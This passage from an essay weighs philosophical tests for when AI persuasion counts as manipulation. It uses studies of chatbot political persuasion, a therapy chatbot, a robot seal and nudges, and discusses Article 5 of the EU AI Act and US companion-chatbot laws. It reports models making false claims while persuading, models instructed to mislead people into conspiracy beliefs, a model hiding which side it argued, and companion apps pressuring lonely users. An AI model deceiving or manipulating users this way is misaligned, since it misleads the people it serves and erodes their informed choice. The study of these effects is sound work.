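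Conformity is less straightforward. If people evolved to copy others because the majority often knows something useful, a chatbot that tells users what most doctors recommend serves that function when the claim is true and defeats it when the claim is made up.

A false promise can manipulate someone whether or not it appeals to an evolved drive. Suppose a chatbot falsely promises a saver a guaranteed return of 12% a year. She might want the money to impress her neighbours, which could well be an evolved drive, or to complete a collection of railway timetables, which presumably isn't. The promise manipulates her equally in both cases. If the return really were guaranteed, the same promise would appeal to the same desire without manipulating her.

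### Facts, personal details and speed

Political persuasion seems to depend more on claims than on emotional pressure. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

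Tailoring messages to each person, a commonly feared method of chatbot persuasion, added only 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5 points. The researchers tested this by giving models a person's opinion and their reasons for it, and by training models on details such as age, gender and party.

The choice of strategy made more difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some psychological techniques, such as reframing the issue to fit the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers did not vary the number of claims directly, so something else about fact-heavy replies could explain part of this association.

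Later experiments came closer to isolating the cause. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had researched the topics and could win up to £1,000. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

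The researchers suggest three reasons why making many claims might persuade people. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Someone persuaded in either of the first two ways could be reasoning well, but someone who counts arguments instead of weighing them is not. The data do not show which explanation is right. The researchers also think long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections.

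Facts matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions after talking to a model. Their second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. A combination of all the strategies, including appeals to emotion, identity and anticipated regret, raised it by 23.7 points.

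An advocate of the evolved-mechanism test could reasonably hypothesize from this that facts change what people believe, while getting them to act requires appealing to evolved drives. But the strategies differed little in their effect on signing. The most effective, at 21.2 points, was helping people form a concrete plan for taking action, which doesn't obviously depend on an evolved drive.

### Falsehoods that listeners don't notice

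In the experiments on 707 political positions, a fact-checking model judged 81% of the claims to be accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot combining the techniques they tested for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The average share of inaccurate claims in their experiments was 16%.

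The false claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it persuaded people no better than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no sign, across all the conditions, that inaccurate claims persuaded people more than accurate ones did. A model pushed to produce more facts may make false claims because it runs out of true ones.

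In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models told to mislead people were, on average, about as effective at promoting conspiracy theories as other models were at debunking them. Requiring models to tell the truth did not make the debunking less effective, so a developer could impose that requirement without losing the benefit.

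These results pose a problem for the evolved-mechanism test, because a chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory and one that debunks it may both rely on people's willingness to believe a fluent, well-informed speaker. A defender of the test can reply that this willingness evolved so that people could learn from one another, and that a lie triggers it without teaching them anything true. The test would then correctly count lies as manipulation. But as with the hotel that invented a shortage of rooms, one can object to the lie regardless of what the listener's response evolved to do.

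The fourth condition, that an output exists because of the response it gets, also causes a problem. Training a chatbot to win arguments might favour long lists of claims, some of them false. If the false claims are a by-product, the list meets the condition but they do not, even though they are what a misled voter would object to.

### Bypassing, hiding and inducing mistakes

The rational-agency test deals with lies more directly, but its defenders disagree about what it means to bypass or corrupt someone's reason. Gorin (2014) examines several versions of the test in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* He treats rational capacities as the abilities to revise beliefs logically, judge options by one's own values, adjust to new information and act on one's conclusions.

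On the simplest version of the view that manipulation bypasses reason, a manipulator bypasses a person's capacity to reason altogether, as when someone controls another person's brain with a device. Few real cases are like this. Gorin describes a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious votes. The politician's plan works only if voters reason from what he says to the conclusion that he shares their values.

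Another version counts influence as manipulation if it produces a state of mind that stops reason from working properly. Officials who frighten the public before introducing a security bill would be an example. But a manipulator can also exploit an existing weakness. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor wants a 90-year-old patient to turn down a scarce treatment. He tells her that 10% of patients die, knowing that she would insist on the treatment if he said that 90% survive.

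Gorin therefore considers a version in which a manipulator keeps a person's rational capacities from serving their purpose, which is to help her achieve her own ends. The patient wants to live as long as she can, but the doctor's wording leads her to choose against that aim. Like the evolved-mechanism test, this version describes manipulation as using part of a person's mind while preventing it from serving its purpose. Natural selection determines that purpose in the evolved-mechanism test, whereas the person's own aims determine it in the version Gorin considers.

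Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different account in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects a person's decisions in a way that she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits AI well, since even the DeepMind model that had instructions not to deceive hid which side it was on. But a good deal of manipulation is open. In Klenk's example, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself, and she can see exactly what he is doing.

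Robert Noggle's account, first published in 1996, covers more cases. It holds that beliefs, desires and emotions can each meet or fall short of an ideal. For instance, a belief should fit the evidence, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of such ideals, and so make a mistake. The relevant ideals are the manipulator's own, much as lying depends on what the liar himself thinks is false.

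Noggle's account explains most of the DeepMind cues without appealing to evolutionary history. An invented danger makes people more afraid than they should be, and a false promise gives them a false belief. The account also exposes a weakness in the DeepMind team's definitions of two cues. Their definitions cover appeals to guilt even when the guilt is deserved, and conformity pressure even when the norm is a good guide. A chatbot that reminds a man that he broke a promise to his sister could therefore count as using a manipulative cue, although he may feel exactly as guilty as he should.

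The account is harder to apply when the manipulator is a language model, which may have no view about how afraid anyone should be. Jason Hanna, another philosopher, thinks the relevant standards are objective. An auditor who agreed with him could ask whether a reply tends to lead people into error, without considering the model's opinions. Honest mistakes would then look like manipulation, so the auditor would also need to ask why the model produces such replies.

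### Victims who make no mistake

The hardest cases for all these accounts are those in which the victim's mind works as it should. In one of Gorin's examples, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months' time. He spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments so that she will believe him, but then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. She had good reasons for everything she believed and did. Gorin still thinks that if she later read about the plan in the man's journal, she could reasonably say that he had been manipulating her.

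In a darker case, James stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. Hoping that Jacques will kill himself, James presents him with the best arguments for atheism, and Jacques reasons his way to that conclusion. James does nothing to stop Jacques from thinking clearly or acting on his own values. A defender of the rational-agency test could say that reason's proper function is to lead people to do what they have good reason to do, whatever they currently believe. James would then fail the test if Jacques was wrong to think that life without God is worthless. This reply does not help with the case of the man and his friend, whose advice was good by any standard.

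Klenk calls such cases "hijacking" and adds two from politics. One politician does not care about the environment but wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. Another makes sexist remarks so that his opponents will protest angrily, because he expects their protests to put off undecided voters. It is reasonable to accept a good argument and to be angry at sexism, so neither the persuaded voters nor the angry opponents fall short of Noggle's ideals.

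These cases also count against the evolved-mechanism test. If reasoning evolved to help people find out what is true, good arguments for protecting the environment serve its function. If anger evolved to make people stand up to insults, the protesters' anger serves its function too, since they are standing up to an insult. If trust evolved to direct people to useful advisers, the friend's trust led to two months of useful advice. An advocate of the test can find other functions that these mechanisms would fail to serve in these cases, but then the result depends on which function she picks.

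A commercial version of the friend's case would be an insurance company that tells its chatbot to give customers accurate advice for a month, so that they will believe it when it recommends an overpriced policy. An auditor who read every message from that month would find no errors and no sign that any of the customers' drives had failed to serve its function.

### How defenders can answer

One could deny that these are cases of manipulation. Politicians often argue for popular policies that they care little about, and many voters assume this and vote for them anyway. The denial is plausible for the environmental politician if her voters would not mind learning the truth, but much less plausible for the friend, who surely would mind.

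A more promising approach is to look for the mistake in what people believe about the person influencing them. The voters are right about the environment but wrong about the politician, and the friend is wrong about why she is getting such good advice. Klenk warns that this approach can become circular. If the voters' error is that they acted on an insincere influence, then manipulation means getting people to break a rule against being manipulated. But one can describe their error without mentioning manipulation. They think the politician cares about the environment, and she doesn't. That could matter a great deal to them, because she may drop the policy as soon as it becomes unpopular.

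This answer works less well for the angry protesters, who may know exactly what sort of man they are dealing with. They may be mistaken only about the effect of their protest. If they foresee that the protest will help him and go ahead on principle, it is hard to say what they are mistaken about, though he has still used their anger for his own ends.

An advocate of the evolved-mechanism test can similarly argue that trust evolved to pick out reliable partners, and that it failed when the friend trusted a man who was planning to deceive her. But he left without telling the lie, so in practice he was reliable. The advocate then has to say whether trust evolved to track what people do or what they intend, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would settle this. The question doesn't arise under the rational-agency test, because the friend's belief that he meant well was false from the start.

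A third answer is to look at how the manipulators chose their methods. The philosopher Claudia Mills observes that a manipulator cares whether reasons work rather than whether they are good. Gorin points out that good reasons can work too. All the manipulators in these cases fit Mills's description, and Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence builds on a similar idea. The fourth condition of the evolved-mechanism test captures part of this idea, but it applies only to outputs that meet the third condition, and these cases don't clearly meet it. An advocate of the test could drop the third condition to include them, but the test would then no longer depend on evolved functions.

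### Is a persuasive chatbot manipulative?

Under the rational-agency test, a chatbot manipulates people when it makes false promises, invents statistics or exaggerates dangers. Accurate arguments pass if the user has a fair chance to weigh them. It is uncertain whether 37 claims in a short conversation give her that chance. Researchers could test this by presenting the same claims quickly to some people and slowly to others, with time to check them. If the people given more time were much less convinced, the volume of claims was probably overwhelming people's judgment. A hidden goal is also a problem under this test when the user wrongly believes the chatbot is neutral.

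Under the consent test, the main issue is the hidden goal. People can agree to hear a one-sided case, as they do when they go to a debate, but only if they know it is one-sided. Akbulut and colleagues told their participants about the deception afterwards and checked that they had understood. A voter who talks to a campaign's chatbot may get no such explanation. Hardly anyone would agree in advance to hear false claims they could not recognize.

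The outcome test is hard to apply here because changing someone's mind is not the same as harming them. The DeepMind team used changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harm, but they call the measure "persuasive efficacy" and accept that it includes honest persuasion. Some of their participants moved towards a riskier fund and others towards a safer one. The effects of political persuasion may also be short-lived, although people could vote before they fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the experiments on political attitudes, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

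The evolved-mechanism test can identify invented dangers as manipulative, and probably undeserved guilt and some kinds of pressure to conform. But it gives no distinctive reason to call a false promise or a made-up statistic manipulative. This is a serious gap because, in the experiments on political opinions, the models persuaded people mainly with factual claims, and listeners could hardly tell which were false.

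## Therapy chatbots, nudges and other welcome uses of the same drives

The evolved-mechanism test misses hidden fees and false promises, and it can also wrongly flag influence that people have good reason to welcome. The diet cola is a trivial example. Some treatments for depression and dementia are more serious examples, because they rely on the same social drives as companion apps.

### A chatbot that people trust

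Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental illness by text. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned some to Therabot and the others to a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives the number of participants as 106, evidently counting only the half who used the chatbot. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Therabot reduced the symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did.

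Therabot's designers wanted people to feel a bond with it. Psychiatric News quotes them as saying that a therapy chatbot should combine proven techniques with the "nonspecific factors" that help psychotherapy work. These include the patient's sense that the therapist understands her and is on her side. Users told the researchers that they could trust Therabot and communicate with it about as well as with a professional.

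The trial doesn't show how much the bond contributed, because people on the waiting list went without the exercises, advice and attention as well as the bond. Researchers could separate the bond's effect from the others by giving some patients the same exercises from a deliberately aloof chatbot, like the coldest model in the steering trials.

Suppose people evolved to trust sympathetic listeners because that trust won them allies who would feed and defend them. Patients trust Therabot, which can do neither, and its designers chose its manner to win that trust, so it meets all four of the evolved-mechanism test's conditions for manipulation. A human therapist would meet them too, since she doesn't feed or defend her patients either. But if trust evolved partly to calm people down, neither therapist would count as manipulative. The test is therefore inconclusive, which is an odd result for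 a treatment that patients sought out and that seems to help them.

### A seal that responds to stroking

PARO is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn child. It moves its flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and cries like a real pup. Care homes use it with people who have dementia, partly because most homes in Australia, for example, do not let residents keep animals, according to *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*.

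Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, ran a trial with 415 residents of 28 Australian homes. In some homes, residents spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. In others, they got the same seal with its robotic features switched off. The rest had their usual care. Assistants filmed the residents, and coders measured how long each person looked at the seal, talked, smiled or seemed agitated. The table gives the statistically significant differences after ten weeks, in standard deviations:

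| Measure | Working seal compared with switched-off seal | Working seal compared with usual care | Switched-off seal compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Talking | 0.29 more | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Signs of pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 more | No clear difference |
| Neutral expression | No clear difference | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
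| Agitation on film | No clear difference | 0.12 less | No clear difference |
| Agitation, rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

This experiment tests evolved cues better than most chatbot experiments do, because the two seals had the same fur, face and weight and differed only in whether they responded. The responses held people's attention but did not clearly improve their mood beyond what the unresponsive seal did. Even the small gains over usual care may come from having something to do, since residents in usual care had nothing to hold while the assistants filmed them.

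Other trials are also inconclusive. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 trials of care robots with 2,476 people, including children. Of seven kinds of outcome, only neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly, by 0.44 standard deviations, and that improvement was usually no longer significant when they left out one of the six trials behind it. They conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use, and that robots should add to human care rather than replace it.

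PARO, a robot seal, plausibly engages the urge to look after the young. There is no pup to keep alive, so the urge doesn't serve its function, and the manufacturer gave the seal its cries and eyelashes to get this response. PARO therefore looks manipulative under the evolved-mechanism test. Some people do find it troubling, but usually because a care-home resident may think the seal is alive. A resident who worries that the seal hasn't eaten is a much more disturbing case than one who strokes it knowing it is a toy. The test can't explain this difference, because the drive, its function and the failure are the same in both cases.

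### Contraception, horror films and pugs

A defender of the test can always dispute what the drive evolved to do in the therapy and robot cases. That is harder with sexual desire, which evolved largely because it led to children. A man on holiday puts on his best shirt, hoping that a woman he has met will want to sleep with him. She does, they use a condom, and they never meet again. He meets all four conditions without manipulating anyone: the shirt engaged her desire, it got the usual response, the desire did not serve its function, and he chose the shirt for its effect.

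If the two were a couple, one could say that sex also evolved to keep partners together, and that their evening served that function. This is plausible, but it doesn't apply to the strangers.

Horror films frighten people who are in no danger. People may have evolved to enjoy frightening stories because stories let them rehearse for real threats, in which case some horror films do serve a function. But audiences don't mind that a film about a haunted doll prepares them for very little.

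Pets trigger the same urge as the robot seal. Breeders have given pugs flat faces and large eyes that resemble a baby's, so the condition about selection is also met. Feeding a pug doesn't help its owner pass on her genes, just as feeding a cuckoo doesn't help a warbler pass on its own, but the owner, unlike the warbler, knows what she is feeding and wants to have it.

### What natural selection favours

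A trait's selected function is the effect that helped to spread genes, but that effect needn't be good for the person who has the trait, or matter to her. The woman on holiday lost nothing when her desire didn't produce a child. If she didn't want one, she used the condom to prevent it.

An output can also serve a drive's evolved function and still wrong someone. Suppose a man secretly replaces his girlfriend's contraceptive pills with sugar pills. Her desire can now lead to pregnancy, as it evolved to do, but he has wronged her badly. Or suppose jealousy evolved to stop partners from having children with rivals. An app that feeds a husband's baseless suspicions until he reads his wife's messages and keeps her at home would serve that function. It would therefore pass the test, but real contraceptive pills would fail because they keep desire from leading to pregnancy.

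Biologists' talk of functions can hide this gap because it sounds evaluative. A heart is "supposed" to pump blood, and one that doesn't is defective. But a defective heart does nothing wrong, and neither does a surgeon who stops a heart to repair it. Moving from "this reply defeats the function of her drive" to "this reply wrongs her" requires a further premise, that people are entitled to have their drives fulfil their functions. Some religious moralists accept something like this premise and condemn contraception for frustrating the purpose of sex, but they derive that purpose from God or human nature, not from which genes happened to spread. Anyone who accepts contraception but condemns the needy chatbot needs a different explanation of why the chatbot's behaviour is wrong.

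### Three repairs

The simplest way to fix the test is to replace the functions that drives evolved to serve with psychological needs. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan list three: autonomy, competence and connection with others. Under this version, an output manipulates someone when it triggers a drive's usual response without meeting the need behind it. Contraception, pugs and horror films don't count as manipulation, but flattery for a dull poem plausibly does, because the poet feels competent without becoming competent.

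This is a clear improvement, but it has nothing to do with evolution. Suppose anthropologists discovered that people acquire the need for competence entirely at school. A language app that faked a student's progress would frustrate that need just as much. Without evolution, the test is an outcome test that measures whether needs are met, plus part of the rational-agency test, since autonomy is one of the needs. It also has the outcome test's faults. The lonely user whom an app frightened into joining a choir with a lie now has friends, so her need for connection is met and the lie counts as harmless.

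A second fix adds the condition that the influencer gains at the person's expense. The cuckoo meets this condition, and the man in the shirt seems not to. Whether the company that made the condom meets it depends on how we measure the customers' loss. In evolutionary terms, the company gained money and its customers lost descendants. To avoid calling that exploitation, we have to measure loss in money, time or well-being, which again gives us an outcome test, with an added rule about who profits.

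The function condition makes the test's verdicts worse. If the jealousy app charged the husband £20 a month, it would gain at his expense, but the test wouldn't class it as manipulative because it served the function of his jealousy. Dropping the function condition would fix that verdict. The test would still miss manipulation for the victim's own good, as when a doctor tricks a patient out of a dangerous habit. It would also wrongly class a pub landlord as manipulative for openly selling a regular a fifth pint that he'll regret.

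Manipulation might also have to be hidden, which would exclude horror films, which announce what they are, and the holiday shirt, whose purpose the woman could see, but some cases of manipulation seem to be open. Some philosophers define manipulation entirely by concealment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes hidden influence from hidden intentions. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. But guilt trips often hide neither the influence nor the intention. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, adds a television advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign, in which a small girl counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. Theorists often treat it as a model case of manipulation, but he finds nothing deceptive in its appeal to fear.

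Adding the function condition to concealment changes the verdict in some cases. Suppose an app secretly arranges for two shy neighbours to keep running into each other, and they become close friends. The influence is hidden, but the friendship fulfils the evolved function of their desire for company, so under the combined test this is not manipulation. Under a test based on concealment alone, it is. That is the better answer, because the neighbours would probably feel that the app had manipulated them, even if they forgave it.

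### Neil Levy on nudges

Evolution has a more promising role in the debate over nudges. Employers can get people to save more by enrolling them in a pension unless they object, and a cafeteria can sell more fruit by putting it at eye level. Critics say nudges bypass people's reasoning. Defenders often reply that some influence is unavoidable, because something has to be at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded train with his rival for a job. He is bound to bump into somebody, but that doesn't excuse him for bumping his rival out of the door.

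The philosopher Neil Levy defends nudges differently, by denying that they bypass reasoning at all. Levy's *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) argues roughly as follows:

1. A mental mechanism is part of reasoning if its function is to respond appropriately to reasons.
2. Many quick, automatic habits of judgment have this function. People treat a default option, or the first item on a list, as something that somebody recommends, and a recommendation is evidence.
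3. A well-designed nudge therefore gives people a reason, through a mechanism whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind.

The idea that defaults and wording carry recommendations comes partly from Gerd Gigerenzer, whose *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) objects to justifying nudges by people's supposed irrationality. Levy's *Bad Beliefs* (2022) cites evidence that someone who thinks well of a research team is more likely to quote its success rate than its failure rate. A listener who responds to the wording is therefore using real information about the speaker's opinion.

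Levy calls this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good one's other evidence or reasoning is. If two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45, the disagreement gives each a reason to check, even though it doesn't show where the mistake is. Levy interprets a study of lung specialists in the same way. When the researchers described a patient, 54% of the doctors ordered a scan. When they said that a colleague had already ordered one, only 29% cancelled it. The researchers called this a bias, but Levy replies that a colleague's decision is also evidence.

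Levy (2017) argues in *Nudges in a post-truth world* that natural selection tends to remove mechanisms that make people reason badly, so we should expect a mechanism that evolved to process information to be part of reasoning. His main example is how people judge a speaker's reliability. Republicans who correct a myth about Barack Obama's health-care reforms persuade people on both sides, because they have no motive to defend the reforms. Choosing such a speaker is a nudge, but it works because listeners weigh evidence sensibly.

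### Honest and counterfeit cues

Levy is defending nudges and doesn't offer a test for AI, but his argument suggests adding a third condition. An output would manipulate someone when it gives an evolved mechanism a cue and the fact the mechanism evolved to detect is absent. A cuckoo chick's begging call gives such a cue, and so does a default that the person who set it would never recommend. Levy says bad defaults undermine autonomy the way lies do, by giving people bad reasons.

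This version can distinguish a pension default from a preselected extra in an online shop. The original test could not, because both rely on inertia. The employer believes the pension is good for most staff, but the shop has no such belief about the extra. The new condition also explains what was wrong with the doctor telling a 90-year-old patient that 10% of patients die. His wording implied that he was advising against the treatment for her sake, when his real reason was that it was scarce. Therabot's attentiveness is an honest cue if attentive replies help the user, but a claim that it had been through a divorce would be counterfeit.

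*Bad Beliefs* gives examples from science. Climate change deniers set up a panel whose reports copied the format and section headings of the UN climate panel's reports, and drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier on promotional material that looked like academic journals. Levy points out that such fakes also damage trust in real journals. They therefore harm even people who were never fooled, and a test based on one user's response would not detect that harm.

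The new condition avoids counting diet cola as manipulation only if it requires that the person takes the cue at face value, and that requirement makes it hard to distinguish from a test for deception.

It also doesn't matter much whether the mechanism evolved. People may learn to treat the default on a pension form as advice, just as they learn to read, and a misleading default would be just as misleading if they did. Levy's own criterion is that a process belongs to reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. He uses evolution as a shortcut for identifying such processes without collecting data, so a researcher who had the data wouldn't need to know whether the process evolved.

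Levy's defence doesn't cover nudges that rely on mechanisms that evolved to produce many false alarms, because he thinks these mechanisms are probably not adaptations for reasoning. If fear is such a mechanism, his argument can't defend a graphic and accurate warning about lung cancer. The original evolved-mechanism test allows the warning, because the smoker's fear does protect her.

Honest cues can also serve someone else's plan. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them, but that this lets designers steer them towards the designers' own ends. The insurance chatbot does this with its month of accurate advice. Geoff Keeling argued that Levy had not shown that nudges of this kind respect autonomy. Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, replies that at most such nudges may threaten autonomy when people use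 them in certain ways. This is a fair defence of nudges, but a regulator still needs to know which uses those are.

Finally, Levy may be wrong that defaults work as recommendations. People rely on them more when they are tired or distracted, which looks like laziness. He replies that a tired person is temporarily less expert and ought to rely more on advice. Both explanations predict the finding, so it doesn't favor either one. An employer could test them by telling some new staff that a computer had picked the default at random. If they stuck with it anyway, they could hardly be treating it as a recommendation.

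### The fling, the seal and the pension form

In its original form, the evolved-mechanism test wrongly classifies the holiday fling, the pug and the haunted doll as manipulative. For Therabot and PARO, the result depends on the function one assumes. The version based on counterfeit cues does much better, but mainly because it checks whether something has misled the person.

Under the rational-agency test, the fling and the film pass easily. Therabot passes as long as it makes no false claims about itself, and good therapy may help people reason better. Pension defaults pass if Levy is right, but not if reasoning has to be conscious. A resident who strokes a seal she knows is a robot is not making a mistake. If staff tell her it is alive, they are deceiving her, although many families would say a kind lie is sometimes justified in dementia care.

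Therabot does better than a waiting list on the outcome test, but that is a low standard. PARO did little harm or good in the Australian trial. A pension default helps most people who would otherwise save too little, but it could hurt an employee with expensive debts. Under this test, the same form would then count as manipulation for her but not for her colleagues.

Consent is straightforward for the adults who signed up for Therabot and hardest for the residents given PARO, the robot seal. Moyle and colleagues got written consent from residents who could give it and from next of kin for the others, and asked every resident for verbal agreement before each session. A resident who can't understand what PARO is can still push it away, but being able to refuse falls short of valid consent. It would be better to ask people soon after a diagnosis, while they can still decide, whether they would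 want a robot pet later and whether they would want staff to correct them if they took it for a real animal.

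## Laws and company rules against manipulative AI

A rule against manipulative AI should let a therapy chatbot win a patient's trust but stop a companion app from begging a lonely user to stay. Legislators and AI companies have tried to write such rules without referring to evolved drives. Most of their rules combine two or more of the rival tests, so what they prohibit in practice depends largely on which element is hardest to prove.

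### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulation in point (a) and the exploitation of vulnerable people in point (b). The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets each clause, but the guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

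Under point (a), an authority has to show that:

1. A company placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
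4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* in effect treats this as a fifth condition.

In the Commission's view, a technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if nobody intended it to manipulate. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate its responses higher when it uses them, and the ban can still apply. The fourth condition of the evolved-mechanism test similarly doesn't require intention. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the company took suitable precautions. It does cover influence that people notice but cannot resist, so a guilt trip isn't exempt just because it is obvious.

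The third condition is a version of the rational-agency test. According to the guidelines, an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. The authority can act before the system has distorted anyone's behaviour if there is good evidence that it is likely to.

The fourth condition is an outcome test, and it excludes a great deal from the ban. The Commission gives two examples of companion apps that imitate human emotion to influence users. The first makes users emotionally dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour, so the ban may apply. The second makes users more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, so it is allowed. In another example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is also allowed, because the discomfort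 of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The app that lied to a lonely user to get her into a choir would probably escape the ban for the same reason.

Authorities decide whether harm is significant by considering how severe, widespread and lasting it is, whether it accumulates, and how vulnerable the people affected are. A farewell message that delays someone by a minute is unlikely to qualify, though thousands of them might. The month-long steering trials would not help an authority much because they found no average effect of warmth on emotional health. An authority would need evidence about users who had fared worse than average.

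Consent matters less, but it can make a technique lawful. The Commission would allow an app that teaches a language through subliminal cues if it operates openly and users freely agree to it.

### Tegan Cohen's objections

The Commission's original 2021 proposal was narrower. It would have banned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups vulnerable because of age or disability, and it covered only physical and psychological harm. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the proposal missed what is new about AI manipulation, which is that software can find one person's weaknesses and adapt to them without her knowing.

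Cohen thought "subliminal" was too vague to enforce because the threshold of conscious perception differs between people and changes with tiredness and hunger. Her borderline example is a budget airline's website that preselects a seat for a fee and mentions the free option in small print. Anyone who looks carefully can see the small print, so it isn't strictly subliminal, but the design relies on people not looking. The Commission's guidelines now cover this kind of "misdirection" by stretching the meaning of "subliminal" to include it.

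She also objected to treating some groups as vulnerable and everyone else as able to look after themselves. The final Act partly addresses this, because point (a) now covers manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and it protects everyone. Authorities will normally ask how a technique affects the average member of the group it targets, but they may consider a particular individual if the manipulation is highly personalized.

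Her third objection still applies. She expected authorities to find it very hard to prove that a system caused harm, because the behavior of deep learning systems is hard to explain. By early 2026, about a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This may mean the burden of proof is too heavy, but the law was also new, and enforcement is split among many national authorities.

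### Whose vulnerability counts?

Point (b) of Article 5 protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision, since the law assumes that these people are less able to protect themselves. It still has to show that the system distorted their behaviour and that significant harm is likely.

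One example in the Commission's guidelines comes close to the evolved-mechanism test. An AI toy gives children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, and so abuses their "natural curiosity and desire for rewards". The Commission objects to the toy because children are bad at judging risk and could get hurt, regardless of what curiosity evolved to do. A child who climbs the shelves may well be learning about her surroundings, which is usually considered the function of curiosity, but the toy is still dangerous.

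Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under point (b), because anyone can be lonely. This could limit the law's use against companion apps. An authority could still bring a case about lonely adults under point (a), but it would have to show that the app impaired their ability to make an informed decision.

### Companion chatbots in the United States and China

New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that that they are not talking to a person. California's, in effect since January 2026, has a similar requirement about suicide. It also requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to remind users known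 to be minors every three hours to take a break. An early version of the California bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this provision.

The Fudan University researcher 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, describes the American approach as procedural. It leaves adults to decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot, and the law intervenes only to prevent extremes such as suicide and self-harm. The notices supply only a small part of what valid consent requires, because users of companion apps usually know that they are talking to software, and neither law requires operators to explain how attachment to it may develop.

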